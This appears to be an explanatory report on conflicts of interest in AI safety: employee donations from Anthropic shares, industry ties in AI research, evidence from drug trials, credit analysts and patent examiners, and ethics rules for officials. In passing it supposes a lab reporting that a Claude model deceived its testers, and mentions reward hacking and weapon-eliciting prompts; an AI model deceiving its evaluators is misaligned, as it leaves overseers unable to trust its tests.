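The donations don't show that employees will fund people who want to stop Anthropic, because those candidates support safeguards that the company also publicly supports. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its staff might readily fund research on verifying such an agreement, but they have much less reason to fund protesters who want Anthropic to stop first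 or who want a permanent ban.

Defenders of the donations also argue that much independent safety research would not exist without donors close to the industry. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, when few governments or traditional foundations took an interest. People who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely than others both to fund work on its dangers and to own AI shares. A rule against taking money from anyone with such a stake might leave many organisations unable to pay staff.

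This is a strong argument for accepting some of the money, but critics of Anthropic could still lose influence even if their own income stayed the same. A gift to an alignment group lets it offer higher salaries, hire people PauseAI also wanted, and send more experts to speak to governments.

Accepting the money can also damage the recipients' credibility. The forum user whom Transformer quoted warned that opponents could portray them as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". An honest evaluator who found an Anthropic model safe might then persuade nobody. Leif Wenar, the Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry, but he thought that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

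New donors could at least reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures. Individual donors can support lobbying groups and unpopular projects that a foundation has to avoid. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as its own marginal grants. Much of this benefit would disappear if the new donors gave through Coefficient or copied its choices. The field would still depend on the judgement of the same few people, and would also depend on Anthropic's share price.

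The prospect of this money may influence nonprofits before they receive any. Pollard reports that charities hope for a share of the windfall, but they aren't counting on getting it soon and don't know what the new donors will want to support. A researcher who hopes to apply next year already has a reason to soften her criticism of Anthropic. She may also fear displeasing donors who would have welcomed that criticism.

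People in AI safety have planned around hoped-for donations before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants ended, and people who had left their jobs to start new projects had to compete for the remaining funding. Anthropic sells real products, so its donors' money should be safer from courts trying to recover the proceeds of a fraud. But its share price could still fall sharply, and organisations that had expanded in expectation of the pledged money would then have to shrink.

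### What the first grants could reveal

Public records do not yet show whether donors who hold Anthropic shares favour work that suits the company. The lock-up still covers most of their shares, and no set of grants announced since the listing is large enough to reveal a pattern.

Anthropic's corporate gifts are easier to see. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of this money went to a campaign for a pause. But managers chose these gifts, and firms rarely pay people to campaign against them, so the list is weak evidence of what thousands of employees will do with their own money.

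In March 2026 one critic of the expected donations listed three outcomes that would confirm the worry within five years: money from Anthropic shares supplies more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, organisations that had recommended binding limits on frontier AI grow more slowly than the field as a whole, and METR grows more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The critic would admit being wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and independent findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

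Writing the predictions down in advance was useful, but some of the results would be hard to interpret. METR refuses certain donations, so it might grow slowly because of its own rule rather than donors' preferences. Groups that call for binding limits might grow slowly because they are less well run, or because donors of every kind consider them too political. The 40 percent figure measures how much the field depends on Anthropic, and that dependence could be high even if the donors were generous to Anthropic's critics.

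A fairer test would compare donors who hold similar views about AI but have different financial stakes. Researchers could check whether Anthropic employees give a smaller proportion of their safety donations to pause campaigns than people who are equally worried about AI but own no Anthropic shares. They could also follow the same donors over time. If employees became more willing to fund Anthropic's critics after selling their shares and leaving the company, the shares or the job had probably discouraged them before. If they began funding critics only after selling their shares, but still worked there, the shares would be the more likely explanation.

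Donor-advised funds will make such a study difficult, because the charities that run them report which organisations received grants but not which donor recommended each grant. Nonprofits could help by publishing how much of their income comes from people who work at frontier labs or own large stakes in them, without naming anyone.

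## Does money, or the prospect of a job, change what researchers study and find?

Funding or the prospect of a job could lead researchers to choose topics that suit a company, report results that favour it, or be lenient towards a firm they hope to join. Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects among AI safety nonprofits. The closest studies compare AI papers by company and university researchers. Medicine, finance and patent law offer better data, because people in those fields can usually tell whether a judgement favoured a company, and sometimes whether it was right.

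### How many AI researchers have industry ties?

AI researchers often publish with companies, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked authors' stated employers in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one author who worked for a company. The share was below a quarter from 2002 until 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

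*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of only 13.3 percent for the same archive in 2022. The two counts probably used different rules for what makes a paper a company paper. The share rises in both, but they can't show whether it matters, because a list of employers doesn't show what the papers studied or found.

Researchers can also depend on companies without working for them. Aitken and colleagues read 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model. Companies build nearly all such models, so a university researcher with no conflict of interest may still be limited to research that those models make possible.

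In an earlier, much-cited study, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the CVs and websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. They reported that 84 percent of the professors had received money from one of these companies at some point, as had 97 percent of those who had published on AI ethics or fairness.

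Those percentages leave out the nearly half of professors whose funding was unknown. The table shows how far the true figures could be from the published ones. The lowest figure is the percentage if none of these professors had a tie, and the highest is the percentage if all of them did.

| Group and type of tie | Professors | Published share | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
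| All computer science, grant or award | 267 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| All computer science, any money | 267 | 84% | 47% | 91% |
| AI ethics, grant or award | 49 | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| AI ethics, any money | 49 | 97% | 65% | 98% |

Even the lowest figures are high, but "any money" includes a summer internship or a PhD scholarship from decades ago, which seems unlikely to sway anyone much. Abdalla and Abdalla compared the companies' behaviour with the tobacco industry's, but acknowledged that they could not prove any intent to distort research. They did not test whether professors with ties to the companies wrote different papers from professors without them.

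### Do companies draw researchers towards some topics?

The most thorough recent evidence on researchers' choice of topics comes from social media research, where scientists depend on companies for data much as outside AI evaluators depend on labs for models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees within the three to five years for which each journal asks authors to declare their interests.

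Forty-nine percent of the papers had at least one such author, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

The 49 percent figure can include papers with no financial tie, since a paper counts if one of its authors had recently written something else with a Microsoft employee. It probably also undercounts financial ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues read the CVs of the journals' academic editors, they found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which those editors had company funding. Their method also misses share ownership and most consulting.

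Editors and reviewers had ties too. About a third of the papers whose academic editor the researchers could identify had an editor with a recent tie, and none of those papers mentioned it. Thirty percent of the few reviewers who let the journals name them had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with a tie, though this assumes that anonymous reviewers are as likely to have ties as named ones.

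To see whether industry ties varied by topic, they sorted the papers into five groups based on the earlier works each paper cited. If companies had no influence on topics, about half the papers in each group should have had industry ties. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, where many studies are experiments with false headlines. They were rarer in research on how the platforms work, which seems more likely to reveal harms caused by a company's design choices.

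This pattern would suit the companies, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. They may have supported people who were already studying users. Suppose ten scientists each write one paper a year, five about users and five about platforms. A company then gives the five who study users data and money that let them write two papers a year each. The share of papers about users rises from half to two-thirds, although every scientist is still working on the topic she chose.

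Food industry funding shows a similar tilt. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises a study in which 40 percent of food companies' research projects concerned lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 percent concerned highly processed food. Here too, the percentages can't show what the scientists would have studied with other funding.

### Topics in AI safety research

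For AI safety, the nearest equivalent is a comparison of companies with universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study divided credit for it proportionally among them.

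Companies devoted 16 percent of their output to safety, compared with 12 percent for universities. But company research concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once a product is in use, such as misinformation and bad medical advice. They found these in 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect such risks.

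Converting their counts into rates gives a more mixed picture.

| Subject of paper | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and factual or coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
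| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without them, the rates are about 32 per 1,000 for universities and 35 for companies. Universities often have medical schools, so the difference in medicine needs no financial explanation. Companies wrote about hallucinations twice as often as universities did, probably because customers complain about them. The difference in misinformation is more suspicious, though it rests on the equivalent of only eight company papers.

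A topic's name doesn't reveal whose interests the research serves. In the social media study, papers on misinformation had unusually many industry ties, perhaps because experiments on false headlines draw attention to users rather than the platform. AI companies could similarly choose between studying criminals who misuse a model and studying harm from the product working as intended. Strauss and colleagues complain that the companies' occasional risk disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious use.

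They blame the companies' priorities on commercial incentives and on "x-risk" ideology, their term for a preoccupation with threats to human survival. These explanations are hard to separate. A researcher who fears extinction would choose alignment over copyright whoever paid her, and many people in AI safety would say alignment is at least as urgent. But alignment research also made the labs' chatbots better products, so a manager who cared only about revenue might also have funded much of it.

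An older study, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020), found even less difference. It searched 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019 for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "AI safety". The proportion of papers containing these words differed by only about three percentage points between companies and universities. A word search is a crude test, since a paper can mention privacy once and ignore it afterwards. The study also found that 15 to 20 percent of purely academic papers thanked a company, and that only three papers of any kind contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

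Companies' choices of topic may matter more than their number of papers suggests. In Strauss and colleagues' data, other researchers cited the average company paper 78 times and the average university paper 22 times. Younger researchers who want readers or a job have reason to choose the same topics as the companies.

None of this measures the influence of donors on AI safety research. The comparison excluded nonprofits such as METR, and its universities were not chosen for their funding. A better study would follow individuals. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company, and the same method would work for people who receive their first large grant from a donor with AI shares. If their topics changed soon afterwards, the money or the new surroundings probably caused the change. If not, the funder had probably picked people whose interests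 it already shared.

### Do sponsors get more favourable results?

Medicine has by far the best evidence on whether money changes what researchers find. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of drug trials declare who paid, and that trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to pool. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. It compared trials sponsored by drug or device manufacturers with trials that had other sponsors.

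The sponsored trials were 27 percent more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored trials would. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their own results less often. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

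By the usual checks, the sponsored trials were about as sound as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. But a company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by choosing an easy comparison. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. Some of the difference in results may also be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to work.

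Sponsorship usually pays for the research, while a conflict of interest in AI often involves a researcher's own wealth. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and checked whether a lead author (the first or last listed) had a personal financial tie to the drug's manufacturer, such as consulting fees, speaking fees or shares. Of the trials whose lead authors had ties, 78 percent found that the drug worked, compared with 52 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for who had funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were still about 3.6 times as high when a lead author had a tie, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.7 to 7.7.

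The source of funding did not predict a trial's result once personal ties were accounted for. Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators' Financial Ties Come Under Close Scrutiny* reports that Lundh found this surprising and hard to interpret. Funding and personal ties are difficult to separate because lead authors had ties in 84 percent of industry-funded trials but only 31 percent of the rest. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) notes that earlier studies of trial authors' ties had reached conflicting results.

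Ahn and colleagues stressed that their study could not show that financial ties caused the positive results. Journals or companies may have left unfavourable trials unpublished. The researchers also counted payments from the two years before publication, when some authors would already have known their results, so manufacturers may have hired people whose trials had gone well. The study provides little evidence about equity, since only 10 percent of the lead authors owned shares, while 39 percent had received consulting or advisory fees.

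Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI safety, and it would be hard to do. A drug trial has a main outcome that clearly favours the manufacturer or doesn't. But if Anthropic's researchers report that a Claude model deceived its testers, the finding could put off customers but also persuade officials that the company is honest and that its models are impressively capable. Two people sorting such papers into "favourable" and "unfavourable" might well disagree.

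The lesson about easy comparisons probably carries over to AI labs' safety tests. A lab chooses which dangers to test for, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, and which result counts as a pass. It could run each test properly and still learn less than a hostile examiner would.

Leaked documents provide some direct evidence that AI companies influence what their own researchers report. In the documents, which Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain subjects. Company results are also harder for outsiders to check. In the 100 conference papers that Aitken and colleagues read, 94 percent of the university teams had released their code, compared with 75 percent of the teams with a company author. Companies have commercial reasons for keeping code secret, so this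 difference is not evidence that their results were wrong.

A lab can also leave an awkward result unpublished. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite reports that it was holding research back for competitive reasons. A study of published papers would miss any bias that arose this way.

The cleanest available study for AI would compare a lab's published result with an outsider's result for the same model on the same test. Epoch came close when it retested OpenAI's o3 on mathematics, but OpenAI had tested a different version of the model. With several dozen such pairs of results, researchers could see whether labs consistently report better scores for their own models than outsiders do, and whether the gap is larger for safety than for mathematics.

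### Do people go easy on future employers?

An evaluator at a nonprofit or government institute may own no shares in the lab she is assessing but still hope to work there. Economists have studied this kind of conflict among credit analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts and often leave to work for a firm they have rated.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts who were about to change jobs inflated their ratings of their future employers. The same analysts showed no sign of inflating their ratings of other firms, so general leniency doesn't explain the result. Market measures of credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

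The study can't show the analysts' motives. Some may have traded a good rating for a job. Others may have come to admire a company, overrated it as a result and then applied to work there. In both cases, the rating misled investors who relied on it.

*It's Showtime*, a paper about stock analysts' careers, cites research by Lourie on analysts who joined a company they had covered. In the year before they moved, they set higher price targets for that company and were more pessimistic about its competitors. An AI evaluator who hoped to join one lab could likewise help it by being stricter with its competitors.

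Research on patent examiners provides a much larger sample. Examiners decide for the US government whether an invention deserves a patent, and some later join firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Their data cover more than a million decisions, according to Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018).

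Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence against an innocent explanation, which is that examiners like to work for inventive firms, whose applications deserve to succeed. People often choose jobs partly by location, so an examiner who later moved to a city had probably considered other employers there too. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they explain that examiners were also lenient towards firms near the one that eventually hired them, even though these nearby firms never hired them. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners and weaker in recessions. Later inventors cited the affected patents less often, which suggests they were worse than usual.

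This is strong evidence that the hope of a job can influence officials who have received nothing yet. But the evidence is about averages, so it doesn't show which examiners were biased.

### When strictness helps a career

The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who had rated 24,406 securities, mostly bundles of loans, between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so the original analysts could not hide their mistakes.

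Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. Kempf tested whether the prospect of such a job had improved their work by looking at sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and at what happened when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year, but rated other kinds of security, left for banks. In both tests, a large rise in an analyst's chance of being hired appeared to make her ratings roughly 40 percent more accurate.

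Kempf also found some favouritism. General optimism did not help an analyst's career, but optimism about one bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire her. ProMarket adds that analysts' ratings of their future employers began to get less accurate during their last year at Moody's. Ambition can therefore make an analyst better at most of her work but worse at the part that concerns a particular firm.

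Research on American bank regulators suggests the same thing. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators left for private jobs in periods of heavy enforcement. If banks mainly hired regulators as a reward for leniency, one would expect the opposite. A regulator who enforces complicated rules strictly can show that she understands them, and banks will pay for that knowledge. But regulators may also leave at such times because banks need more help with the rules, whether or not those regulators were strict themselves.

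Frontier labs probably reward expertise too. They employ people to find faults in their models, so an outside evaluator who discovers a serious one demonstrates a skill they want. This incentive should work well for faults the lab can confirm in minutes, such as a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon.

The prospect of a job does less to encourage accuracy when nobody can check the answer. The analysts Kempf studied had reason to be accurate because later corrections and losses exposed bad ratings. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe may never be corrected. Hoping for a lab job may therefore make her better at finding faults she can demonstrate, without making her more cautious about dangers she can't demonstrate.

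Kempf's method also could not detect an error that all the analysts shared, because she compared analysts at one agency with each other. Ratings of these securities before the financial crisis were far too generous overall. This limitation matters for AI because, if most independent evaluators hope to work at a lab one day, all of them could be somewhat too lenient, and comparing them with each other would not show it.

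Any of these studies would be hard to repeat on AI evaluators. By McAleese's count, METR and the UK AI Security Institute each had only a few dozen technical safety staff in 2025, and such organisations usually publish as a team. Researchers would need private records of what each evaluator concluded before the team agreed on a report, and would need to know where each one later worked.

The small number of AI labs also makes bias harder to detect. A patent examiner deals with thousands of firms and can expect to work for only a few of them, so economists can compare how the examiner treats those few with how he or she treats the rest. An AI evaluator may test models from three or four labs and be willing to work for any of them. If she were equally lenient towards all of them, a study comparing her future employer with its rivals would find no bias.

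## What conflicts do policy researchers and government officials face?

A policy proposal can change the value of every company in the industry, whereas an evaluator's report usually concerns one model. Suppose a think-tank researcher who owns shares in a leading lab recommends that governments license frontier models. Licensing might cost the leading labs months of sales, or it might protect them from competitors who can't afford a licence. Even the researcher may not know whether her advice will raise or lower the share price.

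Bias is harder to detect in policy work than in technical work. Other people can rerun a technical test, but a policy recommendation depends on forecasts and values, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different law. A single policy researcher has less power than an evaluator inside a lab, however, because legislators hear from her opponents before they act, whereas a lab may release a model soon after one team approves it.

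Policy researchers can have the same kinds of conflicts as technical researchers. They also move easily between funders, think tanks, governments and companies. Holden Karnofsky, for example, left a funder for a think tank and then joined an AI lab.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells tools for making AI systems more secure.

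Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later, Sanjana Friedman reported in Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, that the start-up seemed well placed to supply the kind of auditing data the bill would require. Hendrycks might therefore profit from a law that his organisation had helped to draft. Friedman also noted that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

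Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it had no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor, but that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Scott Alexander, a sympathetic blogger, later estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the equity was worth about $20 million, though nobody can value a start-up's shares precisely so soon after its launch. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and told TIME that he held none of its equity and took a salary of $1 a year.

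Giving up the stake removed his financial interest in Gray Swan, though he presumably still wanted his co-founders to do well. Divesting was also unusually easy, because no lock-up applied and he did not need a buyer if he was willing to give the shares away.

Some of the bill's opponents had financial interests too. Fortune (2024) describes fierce resistance from the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill could stifle innovation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, including one that Li founded. No law required Hendrycks, Andreessen or Li to give up any financial interests before trying to influence the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

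### Fellowships paid for by donors

Donors can also pay people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped fund, places technology experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for senators and committees involved in writing AI legislation.

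Critics objected that a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was paying for advice to Congress on how to regulate those companies. They feared the fellows would draw attention towards human extinction and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some also thought fear of extinction would lead to licensing rules that helped the largest labs.

Horizon replied that its fellowships were not meant to promote any policy agenda and that it did not select people for their belief in long-term risks. The offices also choose their own fellows and direct their work. Outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, and many offices could not otherwise afford a specialist.

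Horizon's reply deals with whether it gives fellows instructions, but a funder can influence policy without giving any. If most applicants to a programme already share its donors' concerns, Congress will hear more about those concerns. Researchers could test this by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get it. If the two groups introduced much the same AI bills, the fellows probably had little effect.

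The fellows may own no AI shares, but Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, still held his Anthropic stake when Politico published its report. The stake had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million by the time he gave it away, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

The same article quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI and had previously worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to get started. He joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and had joined by a route that President Trump's administration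 also used to hire AI experts.

This is a good answer to an accusation of breaking the rules, but US ethics law mainly covers what officials, their families and their employers own. It generally doesn't cover the investments of a donor to an official's former university.

### What the law requires of officials

It is a crime for a US executive branch official to work personally and substantially on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law treats the financial interests of a spouse, minor child or outside employer as the official's own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official broke the law wilfully.

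A rule aimed at the handful of companies that train frontier models would probably count as a particular matter, because it affects a small, identifiable group. A national AI strategy that affected employers in every industry probably would not. An official with Anthropic shares might therefore be allowed to help write the strategy but not the rule.

The law exempts small holdings in listed companies. An official can usually work on a matter that involves a particular company while owning up to $15,000 of its shares, or on a more general rule while owning up to $25,000. This exemption did not apply to Anthropic's shares until the company listed in November 2026. At the 23 November price, $15,000 would buy about 170 shares.

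The government can also grant a waiver. An ordinary official can get one only if the person who appointed them decides that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. The standard is easier for members of advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received such waivers in 2025. In November of that year, The New York Times reported that he had kept 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict and said he had followed the rules. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he left the White House early in 2026 for the president's council of science and technology advisers.

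The law also covers prospective employers, but only once an official starts negotiating with one or has arranged to work there. An official who hopes to apply to a lab next year does not break the law by being lenient towards it now. Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners suggests this is a serious gap, since the examiners were lenient even towards firms that never hired them.

Most of these rules do not apply to Congress, which sets its own. A fellow in a Senate office and a fellow in a federal agency may therefore do similar work under different restrictions.

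British civil servants must declare shares that they or their close family own if they could use their official position to increase the shares' value. Their department can then tell them to sell. Officials who break the rule can lose their jobs, but breaking it is not normally a crime. For up to two years after they leave, senior civil servants may also need permission to take new jobs.

The European Union's AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the EU's AI Office and alert it to dangerous models. Panel members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and the public can read their declarations of interests. The independence requirement is broader than the US rules in that it covers a person's ties to the whole industry, not only the matter they are working on. But so many companies now provide AI systems that a strict reading could exclude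 a professor who advises an ordinary software firm.

### Lab staff who move into government

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, according to MeriTalk, had been at Anthropic since December 2024. The Washington Post, quoted on longform.social, reported that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials worried about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior figures had not known about the appointment. A Commerce Department official, however, told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

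The reported objection to Burns was that he had worked for Anthropic, but any shares he still held in the company would have been a separate problem. He had been there long enough for some equity to vest, and criminal law would have required him to sell it, stay out of matters that affected the company, or get a waiver. Selling would have been difficult because Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly.

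Even without shares, Burns would normally have been barred for a year from working on matters involving Anthropic without permission, under a separate rule about former employers. The centre exists to test the models of a few companies, including Anthropic. Staying out of that work would have made Burns much less useful as director, but permission to take part would have raised the suspicion that the rule is meant to prevent.

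The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a scientist who had spent most of the previous four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Fall resigned in July, and Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that the director of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily.

By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The government had avoided one possible source of bias, but people now had reason to doubt that the centre was independent of politicians.

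The British government has openly relied on people from the AI industry. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. The government does not generally publish what its officials own, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether people like them kept shares in their former employers or what their departments told them to do about those shares.

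In 2023 Britain chose the investor Ian Hogarth, who owned shares in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that later became the institute, and announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building large general-purpose models. Selling shares is stricter than declaring an interest and stepping aside from related decisions. It suited this job because the chair of a body that tests frontier models could hardly stay out of decisions about them.

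Former lab employees may find it harder to sell their shares. Before OpenAI relaxed its tender-offer rules in June 2024, a researcher who had left to test the company's models for the government might have been willing to sell her shares, but OpenAI decided whether she could.

### Few rules for think tanks

Think-tank researchers face almost none of these restrictions. The US tax authority asks nonprofits whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but the law does not require one. Most charities do not have to publish their donors' names or what their staff own. The disclosure form for outside experts who testify to the House of Representatives covers related government funding but not shares in the companies under discussion.

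An official who owns $20,000 of Anthropic shares could commit a crime by helping to decide whether the government should test the company's models. A think-tank researcher who owns $20 million of the same stock could write the proposal the official is reading without having to disclose the shares. Some think tanks have stricter rules, but each decides what to ask its staff and what to publish.

Officials exercise public power, while researchers can only try to persuade, and a government that decided who could publish policy advice would threaten free speech. These differences count against banning researchers from owning shares, but much less against asking them to disclose their shares to readers.

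### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would make AI companies richer. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks has made a similar argument about Anthropic since at least October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his reply to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in which he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

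Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens people about AI until governments require companies to get permission to release models, which only the largest labs can afford to do. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reports that he accused Anthropic in March of wanting a "permissioning regime" for models and chips. In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues while Chinese companies faced no such constraints. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them.

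On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list its main proposals:

- Labs would have to assess their models' risks and accept independent audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
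- The government could block the training or release of a model.

Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. He thought the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses were building.

Fixed compliance costs can favour large companies. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so it would spend about 0.015 percent of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half of its revenue. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require.

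Some people who want much stricter regulation also worry about AI companies shaping it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei wanted the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already followed. Karpf was responding to an earlier version of the plan, from September, and thought all its proposals benefited Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that large American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage.

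Safety rules may be easier to capture than most. According to the Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues that powerful companies can exploit such rules for economic or political gain. AI regulators also depend heavily on AI companies to tell them what the dangers are.

### Scott Alexander's replies

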